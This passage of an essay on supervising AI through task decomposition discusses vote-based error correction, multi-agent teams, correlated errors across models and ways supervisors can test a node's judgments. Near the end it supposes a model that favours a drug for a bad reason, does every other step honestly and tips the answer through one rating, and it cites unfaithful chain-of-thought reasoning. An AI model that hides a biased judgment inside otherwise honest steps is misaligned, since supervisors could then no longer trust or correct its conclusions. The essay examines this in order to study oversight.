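Splitting works extremely well on some tasks that need hardly any intuition. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks when they attempted the whole puzzle at once.

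Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used separate calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Several calls voted on each move until one answer was three votes ahead. The system discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

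If a reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, then the chance of making *s* moves without an error is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

where *k* is the lead that the winning answer needs. With one wrong reply in a thousand and no voting (*k* = 1), the chance of completing the puzzle is practically zero. With a lead of three, it is about 99.9%.

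This assumes that a wrong reply doesn't make the next one more likely to be wrong. The assumption held well enough here. When Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 positions, it never got the same position wrong both times. But some positions in the full puzzle needed more rounds of voting than chance would explain, and one took 18.

The researchers supplied the strategy and defined what counted as a step, because they were testing whether models could carry out a plan reliably. Nobody had to find the right subquestion, and every move had a correct answer that a short program could confirm. Voting would be much less reassuring for judging a drug's plausibility.

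### When teams of agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on less tidy work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams a coordinator divided the work, in others the agents talked to each other, and in one kind the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

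| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. The financial analysis score rose from 35% to 63%, while the Minecraft score fell from 57% to 17% with the worst team.

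Several agents could research a company at the same time, each using a different source, but making a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, arrange six blocks and craft the wall. One team gave the recipe to one agent, the list of available blocks to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and discussing them used computation that the team needed for the task.

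The Minecraft result shows that splitting the task was wasteful under a fixed budget, but HCH assumes unlimited labour, and a team with more time might have caught up. Supervisors might also accept a lower score in return for steps they can check.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could do over 45% of the tasks, which suggests that better models will gain less from this kind of teamwork.

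### Checking a node's intuition

Supervisors can find the important intuitions to check by changing one node's answer at a time and seeing how much the conclusion changes. In the drug trial, the plausibility rating would stand out, because sensible people could disagree about it by a factor of ten.

Supervisors could then look at the node's track record. A human expert may need a career to build one, but a model can rate a thousand past drugs in an afternoon. Its copies at other nodes share the record because they are the same model. Supervisors would check whether the drugs it gave a 50% chance of working did work about half the time. The model may have read about these drugs during training, though, so a fair test needs trials that reported their results after it was trained.

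A model's track record is unreliable if it was marked by another model that makes the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models overstated the accuracy of less accurate models they judged, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. Comparing the ratings with real results avoids this.

Asking the node the same question several times takes less work, but it catches only random errors. Rewording the question catches a few more. If one copy says that the drug has a 50% chance of working, another copy should give it about a 50% chance of failing. A model may answer "yes" to two questions that contradict each other and give a different argument for each, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.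 Each version should go to a fresh copy, because the test with hints showed that models can adopt an answer just because they are told they gave it before. But if all the copies learned the same false claim about the drug in training, they will give the same wrong rating however the question is worded.

Supervisors could ask models from other companies, since those models may have learned different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this idea on 71 models and found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time. The mistakes of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

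Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 such questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about ten questions and give the same wrong answer on about three. If they are instead both wrong on 50 and give the same answer on 60% of those, their agreement will make 30 wrong answers look confirmed.

The real problem may be a little smaller than these results suggest. The questions came from a test called MMLU, and Young notes that about 6.7% of its official answers are wrong. If two models both give the correct answer to a question whose official answer is wrong, they will count as sharing an error.

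*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to call in a person, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

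The last check is to wait for the outcome, such as the result of a larger trial of the drug. Errors that the models share can't directly change whether patients recover, but they can determine which outcomes anyone sees. If every hospital's model wrongly rates the same kind of drug as unpromising, nobody will test it or discover the mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated something similar in hiring. Twenty firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some may have been unsuitable.

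### A rescue or a relocation

Reppert and colleagues expected supervision of individual steps to become more practical as models got better at the component tasks. On this view, decomposition can work with models because they have the expertise that people given only short tasks lack. Decomposition also makes that expertise easier to test. A hospital rarely faces the same decision twice, so nobody can build a track record on the whole decision, but supervisors can compare thousands of plausibility ratings with the results of later trials.

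The opposing view is that the tree only moves the problem to the rating. Someone who doesn't trust a model to say whether the drug works has little reason to trust the same model's rating when that rating decides the answer. A model that favoured the drug for a bad reason could do every other step honestly and change the answer by raising that one rating. Boppana and colleagues also point out that developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding their final answers. Using such a model at each node relies on the kind of training that supervising individual steps was supposed to avoid.

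Moving the problem is useful if it ends up somewhere supervisors can test. Drug ratings are a favourable case because companies run many trials and eventually publish results. Suppose instead that the fifth question asks how plausible it is that a new type of AI system will stay honest once it has far more power than any earlier system. Supervisors would have no past cases from which to build a track record, other models may have learned the same mistaken assumptions, and the outcome could arrive too late to help.

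Even then, the top node could report how the probability depends on an earlier judgment, instead of giving a single number. It could report that the drug has a 94% chance of working if that chance seemed to be 50% before the trial, and a 46% chance if it seemed to be 5%. The hospital would then know which judgment it was relying on and could ask a pharmacologist about it.
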